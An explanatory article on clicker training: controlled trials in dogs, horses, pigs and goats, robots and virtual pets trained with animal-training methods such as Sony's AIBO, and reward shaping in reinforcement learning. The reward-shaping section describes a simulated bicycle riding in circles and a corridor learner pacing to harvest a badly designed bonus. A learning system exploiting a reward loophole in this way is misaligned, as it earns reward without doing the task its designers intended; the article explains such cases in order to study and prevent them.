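To find out whether a dog will learn to sit sooner with a clicker, an experimenter has to train some animals with a click and food and others with food alone, because laboratory results like Grice's don't show this. McCall and Burgin made a similar comparison with 48 horses that had learned to press a lever for grain. Over three days and 90 trials, half of the horses heard a buzzer before the grain. These horses pressed no more than the others, and when the grain stopped they gave up just as soon, even though the buzzer still sounded.

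The buzzer had still gained some power to reinforce behavior. When McCall and Burgin made it the only consequence of pushing a flap, horses trained with the buzzer pushed more often than control horses, though only in the first half hour. Dorey and Cox object that pushing a flap resembles pressing a lever, so the horses may have been reusing an old skill. But the control horses had also learned to press the lever, which weakens the objection.

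Williams and colleagues taught 60 horses, divided into six groups, to touch a traffic cone with their noses. The click made no difference to how fast the horses learned or how long they kept touching the cone after the food stopped. Smith and Davis taught Basenji dogs the same task and also found that the click didn't speed up learning. The clicker-trained dogs did persist longer once the food stopped, but they still heard a click for each touch while the other dogs got nothing, so they may have persisted because less had changed for them.

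In *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016) shaped 51 pet dogs to open a bread box fully by pushing up its handle with their muzzles, which dogs don't normally do. A third of the dogs got a click and food, a third got the word "Bravo" and food, and a third got food alone. All three groups needed similar amounts of time and numbers of attempts to learn the task. A week after each dog had learned it, the trainers gave the dog an altered bread box and a quite different box with a sliding door. Most dogs opened both, and the groups again did equally well.

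Shelter puppies make good subjects because few have had any training. Dorey, Blandina and Udell trained some puppies to stay and others to wave a paw. Puppies learning to stay progressed further with food alone than with a click and food, but there was no difference among those learning to wave. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, then ran three larger experiments comparing food alone, food with a click, and food with the made-up word "chee".

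In the first experiment, 89 puppies learned to sit for longer and longer. The requirement rose by three seconds after three successes in a row and fell by three seconds after two failures in a row. Puppies trained with food alone reached longer sits than those trained with the word. The clicker group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. The second experiment tested the idea that a click helps at a distance. The trainer taught 75 puppies to touch a cone, then moved away in steps until she was nearly six metres from it. In the third, 90 puppies had to touch particular blocks in a row of five, which called for precision. Neither the second nor the third experiment found a reliable difference between the methods.

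The experiments could have missed a small effect, but they were large enough to detect a medium or large one, so a big advantage is unlikely, at least for puppies in a single session with an experimenter. Gilchrist and colleagues also mention a study of cats in which food alone did better than food with a signal.

### A click or a word

Many owners say "good dog" where a clicker trainer would click. Thorn and colleagues taught twelve shelter dogs to sit when a stranger approached, six with a click and food and six with "good dog" and food. The two groups improved equally on the first day. When training resumed two days later, the clicker dogs were slower to sit. This result does not support using the click, but with so few dogs it is only weak evidence against it.

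Paredes-Ramos, Diaz-Morales and colleagues (2020) got a different result with pigs. In *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, they taught 20 miniature piglets to fetch objects in ten steps, from paying attention to the trainer to fetching on command. After a correct response, half of the piglets heard a click and half heard "very good", and both groups got food a second later. The clicker piglets needed fewer repetitions overall, and their advantage was in the steps that the trainer had to build up by luring and shaping, such as picking up the object and turning round with it.

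The piglets then had to choose between an object that had earned them food and a new one. This time the piglets trained with the voice made more correct choices. The experiment had no food-only group, so it can't show whether the click helped the piglets or the words hindered them. A spoken "very good" lasts longer than a click. The piglets had also heard people talk since they were a few days old, and a familiar sound may be harder to turn into a signal for food.

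Karen Pryor has offered a bolder explanation of why a click might work better than a word. In *The Neurophysiology of Clicker Training* (2005), she and the veterinary neurophysiologist Barbara Schoening suggest that a sudden sharp sound reaches the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, before it reaches the cortex, whereas the animal must first recognise and interpret a word. Pryor calls this a hypothesis and "not data or evidence". She also reports that dog-training classes with clickers tend to finish a six- or eight-week course with two or three weeks to spare, compared with classes that use the word "yes". These were not controlled comparisons, and the instructors presumably hoped for a particular result.

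### The trials in which the click won

Langbein and colleagues' study of dwarf goats was for a long time the main evidence that adding a signal works better than giving the reward alone. The goats had to pick the correct shape on a touch-screen to get a drink of water. Those that heard a tone before the water reached the required accuracy in fewer trials. But they also heard a different tone after each mistake, while the other goats heard nothing. This immediate feedback on errors could account for some or all of the gain.

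Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025) provide more convincing support in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*. They trained 28 young Labradors to find a target odour in a row of boxes, sit beside the right box and point their heads at it. For 14 dogs the trainer clicked and then threw a ball, and for the other 14 he only threw the ball. In the last stage the dogs worked off the leash, with the trainer about two and a half metres away. The clicker dogs finished this stage in an average of 36 trials, compared with 68.2 for the others.

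The four earlier stages showed no reliable difference. If anything, the figures for the last stage understate the gap. All of the clicker dogs met the standard, but five of the ball-only dogs used up all their sessions without meeting it, and the researchers moved those five on with a notional six extra trials each.

In the test that followed, both groups found the odour equally well, but the clicker dogs were better at showing where it was. They faced the box in 92% of trials, against 69% for the others, and sat about nine centimetres closer. This may be because the click came about one second after the correct response, while the ball came more than three seconds after it in both groups. In three seconds a dog can look up at the trainer or start backing away to catch the ball, and the ball then reinforces that behaviour instead. One of the dogs trained without a click developed a habit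 of lifting a paw.

Finally, the researchers withheld the ball from all the dogs for ten trials. The clicker dogs, which still heard clicks, kept alerting to the odour 98% of the time, while the others averaged 85% and became less likely to alert as the session went on. This looks like conditioned reinforcement, though it has the same weakness as Smith and Davis's result. The study also had just one trainer, who knew which dogs were in which group. He was experienced with both methods, so clumsy ball-throwing is unlikely to explain the difference.

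### Why the results differ

Clicker trainers can reasonably respond to the negative trials that a click adds nothing when food arrives immediately. As Dorey and Cox acknowledge, most of these trials used a simple behaviour and delivered the food right after it, whereas many trainers use a clicker precisely because they can't get food to the animal in time. *Effect of Attentional Bias on the 3D Rotated Objects Recognition Ability* (2023), an experiment in which dogs touched a target far from their owners, used clickers for this reason, even though its authors knew of a study that had found no benefit for learning.

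This answer is incomplete, because food in the trials was not always as prompt as it sounds. Gilchrist and colleagues timed a sample of their sessions from video, which they say no earlier comparison of this kind had done. In the first two experiments, the puppies waited an average of between 2.5 and 4 seconds for food, about as long as Lazarowski's Labradors. The click had a delay to bridge, but it didn't help the puppies.

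Spence's idea offers one explanation. A puppy that has just sat down can see the trainer reach for the hot dog, which signals that food is coming. Chiandetti and colleagues suspected something similar in their experiment, in which the trainer bowed towards the spot where she always put the food. If so, the "food alone" groups also had a signal, but a visible one. Dorey and Cox note that such a signal could even prevent an animal from learning about the click. Under Rescorla and Wagner's model, learning depends on surprise, so an animal that already expects food because of the trainer's movements would learn little about the click.

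A dog has to watch the trainer to see a visible signal. That does no harm when the task is to sit or touch a cone, but it's a problem when the dog has to keep its eyes on a box. This may be why the Labradors benefited from a click and the puppies didn't. The explanation fits both trials, but neither tested it.

The click may also have been too weak in some trials. Feng and colleagues note that studies of pets and horses typically paired the signal with food about 20 times, in animals that weren't especially hungry. Skinner used 50 to 200 pairings, with hungry rats. However, Lazarowski and colleagues also used 20 pairings, with a ball instead of food, and found clear effects. Their dogs came from a line bred to be keen on toys, so the number needed may depend on how much the animal wants the reward.

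Using a clicker can even delay the food, because a trainer standing beside her dog with a treat in hand has to click before she feeds. In the third puppy experiment, the group that waited least for its food did best and the group that waited longest did worst, although the differences were small and could easily be due to chance.

Some of the benefit may go to the person. Pryor suggests that using a clicker makes people watch the dog more closely and improves their timing. Feng and others asked owners to teach their dogs six behaviours at home, with or without a clicker. Owners with a clicker rated the nose touch as less challenging to teach, but the groups gave similar ratings for the other five behaviours. The researchers didn't measure how well the dogs learned, so the study doesn't rule out Pryor's suggestion. The trials with expert trainers were unlikely to detect such a benefit, because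 experts already have good timing.

### What the meta-analysis measured

Advocates of clicker training can cite *What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 34 studies that reports a medium-sized effect. The figure comes from only six of the studies, which included 23 dogs, horses and goats in total. Each of the six followed individual animals before and during training. The review measures the effect with Tau-U, which reflects how much an animal's scores from the two periods overlap. Tau-U is 1 when every score during training is better than every earlier score, and it averaged 0.77 across the six studies.

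The comparison was with a period of no training. The result therefore shows that clicker training as a whole works, which is unsurprising because it includes food, but it doesn't show what the click contributes. *Clicker Training Mice for Improved Compliance in the Catwalk Test* (2022) has a similar limitation. Clicker-trained mice ran faster along a test corridor and needed fewer runs, but the training had also given them practice in the corridor.

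The review is useful mainly for showing what the studies left out. Of the 34 studies, 68% didn't clearly state the time between the behaviour and the signal, and 59% didn't state the time between the signal and the food. These two intervals matter most if the click's purpose is to make up for delay.

There is good laboratory evidence that delaying food slows learning, and that a signal predicting the food can recover much of the loss. The claim that clicks speed up ordinary training lacks such support. Most trials with a food-only group found no gain from clicks, and the best trial that did find one involved a precise posture and a reward thrown from a distance. Gilchrist and colleagues propose an experiment that would help settle the matter, in which trainers vary the delay before the click and the delay before the food.

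## Robots and virtual dogs trained like animals

Between 1997 and 2002, three groups built machines that a person could train with methods openly borrowed from animal trainers. The machines were a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University, an animated dog at the MIT Media Lab, and an enhanced version of AIBO, the four-legged robot that Sony sold as a pet. Nearly all the trials comparing a click plus food with food alone came later, so the designers relied mostly on the clicker's reputation. They also had to decide how a reward should affect a machine that does not get hungry.

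### A robot with one instinct

The learner in the corridor of five cells starts with no habits and has to find out by trial that walking right leads to the mat. Saksida and Touretzky (1997) pointed out in *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control* that animals, by contrast, bring a good deal of knowledge to each new task, and that their learning shows many subtle effects that machine-learning researchers had ignored. Saksida and Touretzky were therefore not surprised that robots learned less robustly than animals, and they thought that a serious model of instrumental conditioning (another name for operant conditioning) might improve machine learning.

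In *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997) trained a robot named Amelia, which had a gripper and a colour video camera and started with an innate behaviour, the pursuit of objects. They represent an innate behaviour as a sequence of actions together with the conditions that enable them. For instance, a robot might drive forward only while it has an object in view. The trainer's well-timed rewards trigger several mechanisms that edit this sequence. An edit can greatly change the size of a movement or shift its direction, and the robot can later edit the result again.

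This is similar to the spin lesson, in which the trainer extends a small swing of the head into a full circle. Amelia learned several distinct tasks, all variations on object pursuit, and the model reproduced some basic phenomena of instrumental learning in animals. A robot built this way can learn quickly if the new task resembles something it already does, but the innate behaviour also limits what a trainer can teach it. Amelia's designers could choose the instinct to suit the lessons, whereas the Brelands had to work around the instincts of their raccoons and pigs.

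### An animated dog

Bruce Blumberg's group at MIT learned about clicker training from Gary Wilkes, the dog trainer who ran the early seminars with Karen Pryor. In 2002 Blumberg and colleagues presented an animated dog that people could train with a clicker. It learned sequences of actions and tied them to spoken cues. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone singled out this ability as especially interesting.

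The virtual dog used reinforcement learning. A standard learner needs a fixed list of states and a fixed list of actions before it starts, but a pet has neither. It has to discover which sounds to tell apart, which movements are worth learning, and which movement earns a reward after which sound. Blumberg's group had the dog learn all three together, because progress on one makes the others easier. For example, if lying down earns food only after the trainer has said "down", the food is evidence that "down" is a sound worth recognising. The dog could also form a new action by taking a new path through the poses it could adopt.

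### Why the AIBO team chose shaping

Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, roboticists at Sony's laboratory in Paris, adapted clicker training to a physical robot. They published the method in 2002 with Enikő Kubinyi and Ádám Miklósi, biologists from Budapest who study animal behaviour. The patent on the method, *Training of autonomous robots*, credits Pryor and Wilkes with popularising clicker training for dogs. It traces the theory to Skinner, but cites a book of his from 1938, five years before he first shaped an animal by hand.

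AIBO came with many pre-programmed behaviours and switched between them according to its internal drives and what it encountered. It often chased and kicked a ball, but its owner would almost never see its special dances and gymnastic moves. The patent compares such a robot to a wild animal and supposes that owners would enjoy taming it, which means getting it to perform a chosen behaviour on a spoken command.

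The usual way of teaching a dog to sit is to repeat "sit" while pushing its rear to the floor. According to the patent, the dog then has to attend to the word and the push at once, can't tell which part of its behaviour the word refers to, and often hears the word while still standing. Professional trainers get the dog to perform the behaviour first and teach the word for it afterwards. The patent compares five ways of getting the dog to perform the behaviour.

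| Technique | What the trainer does | Drawback for a robot like AIBO |
|---|---|---|
| **Modelling** | Pushes the body into position | The robot needs a program for responding to the push, and the method hardly extends beyond static positions |
| **Luring** | Leads the learner with a toy or treat | It suits only positions and very simple movements |
| **Capturing** | Waits for the behaviour to occur, then rewards or names it | Rare behaviours take too long to appear |
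| **Imitation** | Performs the behaviour for the learner to copy | It needs more computing power than such robots had |
| **Shaping** | Rewards steps towards the behaviour | None given |

Luring already worked on AIBO to a small extent. Sony had programmed the robot to be attracted to red objects, and some owners used them to lead it around.

The team tried capturing on a simple prototype that performed random behaviours. To teach the word "sit", the trainer waited until the robot happened to sit and then said the word. This worked badly once there were many behaviours to name. Suppose, for example, that a robot picks at random from 100 behaviours. A trainer who wants to see it dig will wait for 100 behaviours on average. Now suppose that each behaviour leads to only ten others, and that the trainer can keep the robot near anything that resembles digging. If two other behaviours lie between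 standing and digging, she waits for about ten behaviours at each of three stages, or 30 in all.

The patent rates shaping as "not used yet" for autonomous robots, but a trainer had shaped the robot Amelia some years earlier. The patent's narrower claim, that AIBO was probably the first robot trained by a method like clicker training, is more plausible. The patent also mentions an attempt in 2000 to clicker-train an on-screen character.

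### From sitting to digging

AIBO's designers first needed a substitute for the food used to train animals. In principle, they could have used anything that satisfied one of the robot's drives, such as recharging its battery, but this was impractical. Instead, they programmed the robot to treat a pat on the head, detected by a pressure sensor, or the word "Bravo" as a primary reinforcer.

The designers used the word "good" in place of the click. The trainer said "good" and then gave the primary reinforcer, a pat or the word "Bravo", preferably more than 30 times. The robot kept count, and once a signal had come before the primary reinforcer often enough to be statistically significant, it registered that signal as a secondary reinforcer. It might show this by flashing its eyes, moving its tail or making a happy sound. The patent also describes a shortcut in which pressing twice on the robot's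 left front foot could make it register the next signal immediately, without any pairing. The designers wanted owners to choose their own signal because owners would find that more satisfying.

To respond to "good", the robot needs a measure of how close its behaviours are to one another. The team considered calculating this from features of each behaviour, such as its starting position, the body part involved and its apparent purpose. This was quick to set up, but it made the robot's next move hard to predict. They preferred to draw a graph by hand. Each behaviour in the graph links to those that may follow it, and each link has a probability, so the designer can keep dances and gymnastics rare.

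In the patent's example, the trainer teaches the robot to dig, which means sitting and scratching the ground with its left front paw while its head follows the movement. The robot starts on its feet. The trainer stays silent when it walks and again when it raises its left front leg to kick. Then it sits, which digging requires, and she says "good".

The robot now tries behaviours linked to sitting. It pushes with both front legs, and the trainer says nothing. It lifts its left front paw as if to wave hello, and she says "good" again because digging uses that paw. After several other movements of the same leg, the robot digs, and she says "Bravo".

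The trainer could also have said "good" for the kick, which uses the correct leg, and then waited for the robot to sit. From there it could have reached digging. She can't see the graph and has to guess at it from what the robot does, so training goes smoothly only if her idea of a step in the right direction roughly matches the designer's. People disagreed most about links that depended on a behaviour's apparent purpose.

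After "Bravo", the robot waits for a command word. It repeats the word, or blinks if it can't speak, and learns the word only when it hears it again. If the second word doesn't match the first, the robot hangs its head.

The robot still cannot determine whether "dig" refers only to the digging or also to the earlier actions that earned a "good". AIBO solves this small credit assignment problem by testing. It first performs the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. If the trainer says "Bravo", "dig" comes to mean the whole sequence. If she doesn't, the robot tries shorter versions until she approves one or only the digging is left. An owner can therefore use the same method to teach a single behaviour or a routine, depending on when she gives the last "Bravo".

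### A click that means "look nearby"

Many dog trainers give food after every click, but AIBO's trainer says "good" several times and gives the primary reinforcer only at the end. The patent describes training dogs the same way. In its version of the spin lesson, the trainer clicks for each small turn and gives the dog a treat only after a full spin. So the change was already in the team's account of animal training before they applied it to a robot.

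With a real dog, "good" could quickly lose its effect if "Bravo" rarely followed, as the sound did with Skinner's rats when no food came after it. The patent describes no such loss for AIBO, and "good" keeps its effect however rarely "Bravo" follows. In this respect "good" is less like a click than like the "keep-going signal" that some trainers also use to encourage an animal to continue what it is doing.

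The name "secondary reinforcer" doesn't fit very well either. In the patent's preferred version of the method, the graph never changes, so hearing "good" after sitting doesn't make the robot sit more often from then on. The word therefore doesn't meet Skinner's definition of a reinforcer. It directs the robot's search towards behaviours linked to sitting, and the robot remembers having sat in case "Bravo" follows.

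The patent also describes a version in which "good" does reinforce. The graph starts very large, with all links roughly equally probable. If the trainer says "good" when the robot goes from sitting to waving, the robot explores from the wave as before, but the link from sitting to waving also becomes more probable. Over time the robot favours the transitions that the trainer finds natural. This would help with the mismatch between the trainer's idea of closeness and the designer's. The patent calls this version more complex but "much more interesting".

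AIBO's trainer also needs a click less than a dog trainer does. Saying "Bravo" takes about as long as saying "good", so there is no delay to make up for. The robot needs two signals because one continues the search and the other ends it.

"Shaping" is also a loose term for this lesson. Unlike the dog's spin, AIBO's digging was already in its software, and the trainer only helps the robot find it and gives it a name. The only new thing she can create is a sequence. The patent also proposes a use closer to what Skinner did with his pigeon. To teach the name of an object, the trainer says "good" as the robot directs its attention closer to the object, "Bravo" when it attends to the object itself, and then the name. Direction can vary by degrees, so the trainer could reward closer and closer approximations.

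### How well the training worked

The patent says a number of people trained an AIBO by this method, with an external computer recognising their speech and exchanging data with the robot by radio. Those with no experience of dog training didn't find the technique natural but seemed to understand and apply it without difficulty. They treated it as a game and competed to teach the robot rarer and funnier behaviours. Many found they could reach an even stranger behaviour faster by starting from one they had already taught, such as digging. The patent doesn't say how many people there were, how long they took or how often they failed, and it doesn't compare the method with any other.

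Knox and Stone credited Kaplan's and Blumberg's groups with new ways of teaching sequences of poses, but noted that neither had evaluated its dog system with an explicit performance metric. They also thought it unclear whether the methods would work for more complex tasks. AIBO's graph gives good reason for that doubt, because someone has to draw it by hand and decide which behaviours are close. According to the patent, designing a natural graph is difficult.

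*Improvement in human-robot relation through lifelike learning ability* (Tanaka and Oka, 2006) provides some of the missing figures for a different system. Tanaka and Oka also wanted owners to train AIBO like a dog, but they cite neither Kaplan nor Blumberg. They built in modelling and luring, the techniques that the Sony patent had set aside, as reflexes. The robot sat when someone pressed the rear of its back, and it raised a paw when something moved in front of that paw.

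The user says "sit", and if the robot has nothing stored for that word, it records its own responses to what the user does next. When it hears the word again, it replays the recorded actions, each with a probability that depends on a score, and then asks for a pat. A pat raises the scores of the actions it has just performed and lowers the scores of those it left out, since it earned the pat without them. A slap has the opposite effect. When the score of an action rises, the new score is

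$$R_t = R_{t-1} + \frac{1}{5 + i}\,(1 - R_{t-1})$$

Here $R_{t-1}$ is the old score and $i$ is the number of steps between the action and the point in the sequence where the feedback came. An action with a score of 0.5 rises to 0.6 if the pat comes at that action, and to 0.55 if the pat comes five steps away. Credit shrinks with distance, roughly as a biscuit has less effect when it comes late. To lower a score, the robot uses the same formula with 0 in place of the 1 in the brackets. It deletes any action whose score falls too low.

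Five university students trained the robot to sit in 5 to 8 minutes and to give a paw in 8 to 15. They then trained a sham version that ran a preset performance more and more reliably, whatever feedback it received. Training the sham took about as long, but four of the five thought it was slow. All five preferred the version that really learned, and only one felt any communication with the sham.

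The students always trained the real learner first, so they may have been tired or bored by the time they reached the sham. In an earlier pilot, Tanaka and Oka set the sham to improve faster and let people train as they liked, and people enjoyed the sham more than the real learner. Enjoyment is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot is learning from its trainer, and it is most of what the patent reports for AIBO.

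### What became of the idea

Other groups continued to compare robots to dogs but borrowed different parts of dog training. *Training AIBO like a dog* (2004) used a model of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, to teach the robot what its owner's commands meant. Like the AIBO team, Luciw and colleagues turned to shaping in *Reinforcement-Driven Shaping of Sequence Learning* because, as their robot's stock of behaviours grew, waiting for it to find a useful sequence at random became impractical. Washington State University's *Teaching Robots New Tricks* describes a project in which researchers planned to give a robot increasingly hard tasks and tell it only whether it had been good or bad. They recruited dog trainers for online studies.

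Some later comparisons are looser. The World Economic Forum's *Old dog training methods teach robots new tricks* (2020) reports that positive reinforcement let a robot called Spot learn to stack blocks in days instead of the usual month. The resemblance to dog training is slight, because Spot taught itself, with no trainer watching for the right moment to click, and all reinforcement learning rewards good actions.

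Knox and Stone's work descends most clearly from the two dog systems, both of which it cites as earlier work on learning from a human trainer. Their system, TAMER, learns to predict its trainer's approval and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval, without using AIBO's graph or its two signals. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* later applied TAMER to a physical robot, which learned several behaviours with no change to the algorithm. AIBO's graph tied training to one robot's list of behaviours, whereas a learned prediction can cover situations the trainer has never commented on.

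Later work uses luring too, which the patent described as little used in robotics. In *Teaching Robots Like Dogs*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) combine it with gestures and speech to teach legged robots agile navigation. A wheeled robot has also learned from a lure.

The designers of these systems mostly kept the trainer who watches and judges each attempt, and several kept the progression from easy steps to hard ones. AIBO's designers also kept the rule that the command word is added last, but they changed the click from a signal that food is coming into an instruction to search nearby. Knox and Stone dropped the click. In their paper, "clicker training" means training in which the person can give only positive feedback. A program can treat a button press as the reward itself, so it doesn't need a sound to stand in for food until the food arrives.

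## Reward shaping: how a training method became a formula

AIBO and the virtual dog learned from a person who watched them, but most machine-learning research on shaping involves no such person. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) noted that researchers had used the term for a variety of methods, and singled out two. One makes a single task gradually more complex until it reaches its final form. The other keeps the task the same and adds reward for progress. Machine-learning researchers now mostly mean the added reward by "shaping", but staged difficulty came first and is closer to what an animal trainer does.

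### Balancing a pole in stages

In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto simulated a cart on a short track with a pole hinged to it. Fifty times a second, a learning program pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force. It got feedback only when it failed, which happened when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. They counted failures until the program kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, a little over three minutes. They then compared programs that faced a hard version of the task from the start with programs that mastered easier versions first.

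| Final task | Average failures, starting with the final task | Average failures, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times heavier | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and heavy | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Track of 2 metres instead of 4.8 | more than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |

Training in stages helped most on the short track, which the program attempted after training on tracks of 4 and then 3 metres. With the heavy pole, stages did not reduce the total number of failures. A program that could already balance the light pole failed only 20 more times while learning to balance the heavy one, but it had failed 68 times while learning the light one.

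Selfridge and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of easier tasks to how little information the feedback contains. A signal that marks only failure doesn't distinguish a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one, so it can't guide the program toward gradual improvement. On an easier version of the task, the program sometimes succeeds. The experimenter only needs to know which versions are easier, not what good control looks like.

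These experimenters changed the pole and the track but kept the requirement the same, whereas a dog trainer changes what the dog must do to earn a click. They called this "training" and cited no psychologist, so their paper shows a resemblance to Skinner's method but no evidence that they borrowed it. Barto was using Skinner's word by 1992, when he and Vijaykumar Gullapalli published *Shaping as a Method for Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*.

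### A program in the trainer's place

In *Robot shaping* (1994), Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used reinforcement learning to "shape" robots towards a behaviour chosen in advance. Their small mobile robots learned, for instance, to follow a light or to run for shelter when they detected a loud noise. Each robot's controller was a set of rules of the form "in this condition, do that", each with a strength. A reward strengthened the rule that produced the latest action, and part of the gain passed back to the rules that had triggered it.

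A separate reinforcement program judged each of the robot's actions and supplied the rewards. *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's 1999 review of Dorigo and Colombetti's book, says that the program "alternately whacks the robot and tosses it a biscuit". Rewards and punishments together worked better than rewards alone. Dorigo and Colombetti mostly avoided delayed reward because they saw no good way to work out which of many earlier rules had earned it.

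They also taught complex behaviour in parts. One set of rules learned to chase lights, another learned to hide from noise, and a third then learned that hiding takes priority. This was faster than teaching everything at once, because the chasing rules could ignore noise and the hiding rules could ignore light. But whoever wrote the reinforcement program had to know how the robot divided up the job.

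*Incremental Robot Shaping*, by Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues including Dorigo and Colombetti, describes its training method as "loosely derived from experimental psychology" and cites Skinner's 1938 book, as the AIBO patent does. The citation suits the robots rather well, because an apparatus delivered the food in Skinner's experiments of that time, and a reinforcement program is also an apparatus that someone sets up in advance. Unlike a feeder wired to a lever, however, the program can reward partial progress.

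Urzelai and colleagues warn that a trained robot can disappoint either because it didn't learn what its designers taught or because it perfectly learned the wrong lesson. The standard example of a wrong lesson, which came soon after, involved a bicycle.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. They credited behavioural psychology with ideas for such two-part problems. An untrained program falls off long before it nears the goal, so rewarding it only at the goal teaches it very little. In their first experiments, they therefore also rewarded it for driving towards the goal.

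Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theory that followed, quotes their explanation that they had rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but had not punished it for driving away. It therefore earned a bonus on half of every circle and lost nothing on the other half. According to Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, they tuned the bonus by hand until the bicycle could both stay upright and head the right way. The designer of another bicycle would have to repeat that tuning.

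The same thing can happen in the corridor of five cells, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the mat in cell 5. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. A learner that steps from cell 3 to cell 4 and back has earned 1 and is where it started. Without discounting, it can earn unlimited reward by pacing, without ever reaching the mat. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to walk to cell 4 and then pace between cells 3 and 4 forever, for a return of 6.16 from the start, compared with 4.17 for walking straight to the mat.

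### A bonus that cancels

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of bonus that never changes which policy is best.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls the result a breakthrough, after earlier bonuses had changed the best policy in unpredictable ways. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is a rough guess at how good a place it is to be. The bonus for an action $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$ is

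$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the mat, which gives −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 for cells 1 to 5. With $\gamma = 1$, each step forward earns a bonus of 1 and each step back a bonus of −1. The bonuses for any lap, such as from cell 3 to cell 4 and back, now sum to zero.

The same cancellation works over a whole run. If the learner passes through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$, its discounted bonuses add up to

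$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice with the same weight, once with a plus sign when the learner arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the run ends on the mat, the final term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ is zero because the mat's potential is zero. If the run never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, that term shrinks towards zero. In both cases the learner collects $-\Phi(s_0)$ in total, which is 4 from cell 1, whatever it does.

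| Return from cell 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Walk straight to the mat | Pace between cells 1 and 2 for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.73 | 0 |
| With 1 extra for each step forward | 4.17 | 5.26 |
| With the potential-based bonus | 4.73 | 4.00 |

The potential-based bonus adds 4 to both columns, so walking to the mat keeps its lead of 0.73.

Klassen sets out the general proof in terms of action values. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the best action after that:

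$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

The terms $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ are the bonus $F$, so this is the same equation as before, for a task with reward $R + F$ and best action values $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount and keep their order. The shift is also the same for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

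When $\gamma = 1$, the task must also have an end state that gives no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach it. The shift in values also assumes that the end state has a potential of zero. Strictly, the corridor doesn't guarantee that every policy reaches the end state, because a learner can pace for ever. It would if each move had a small chance of going in a random direction.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this form is necessary if the rules for moving between states can be anything at all, an assumption stated in *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes. A designer who doesn't know those rules or the task's own reward can't be sure that any other form of bonus is safe. In a single known task, other bonuses may do no harm. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a bonus of 0.1 for each forward step in the corridor leaves the mat the best choice, and pacing becomes the better choice only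 when the bonus exceeds about 0.27. But if the mat's reward falls from 1 to 0.1, the 0.1 bonus is enough to make the learner pace. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later worked out every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

### Why a safe bonus may not be a useful one

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly a learner finds it. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, in the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct move brings a combined reward of 0 in every cell, while a step back from cell 4 brings −0.19. The learner can therefore judge an action after a single step, which Laud calls a *reward horizon* of one. But a designer who knew all the true values would already have solved the task.

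A potential based on a rough guess can be enough to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this in a square grid where each move went as intended 80% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. They estimated the distance to the goal, divided it by 0.8 to allow for wasted moves, and used the negative of the result as the potential. They also tried half that potential. Laud reports that their learners sped up, but he points out that Ng, Harada and Russell did little to analyse which bonuses speed learning and which slow it.

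*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that store an estimated value for each action. One receives the potential-based bonus, while the other receives no bonus but starts with each estimate higher by $\Phi(s)$. The paper shows that if both have the same experiences, they change their estimates by the same amounts.

One step in the corridor illustrates this, again with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first learner starts with every estimate at 0 and moves from cell 3 to cell 4. Its bonus is $0.9 \times (-1) + 2 = 1.1$, so its error is 1.1. The second learner starts with estimates of −2 in cell 3 and −1 in cell 4. It gets no bonus, but its error for the same step is $0.9 \times (-1) - (-2)$, which is also 1.1. Nearly all methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates within a state, so the two learners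 also behave alike.

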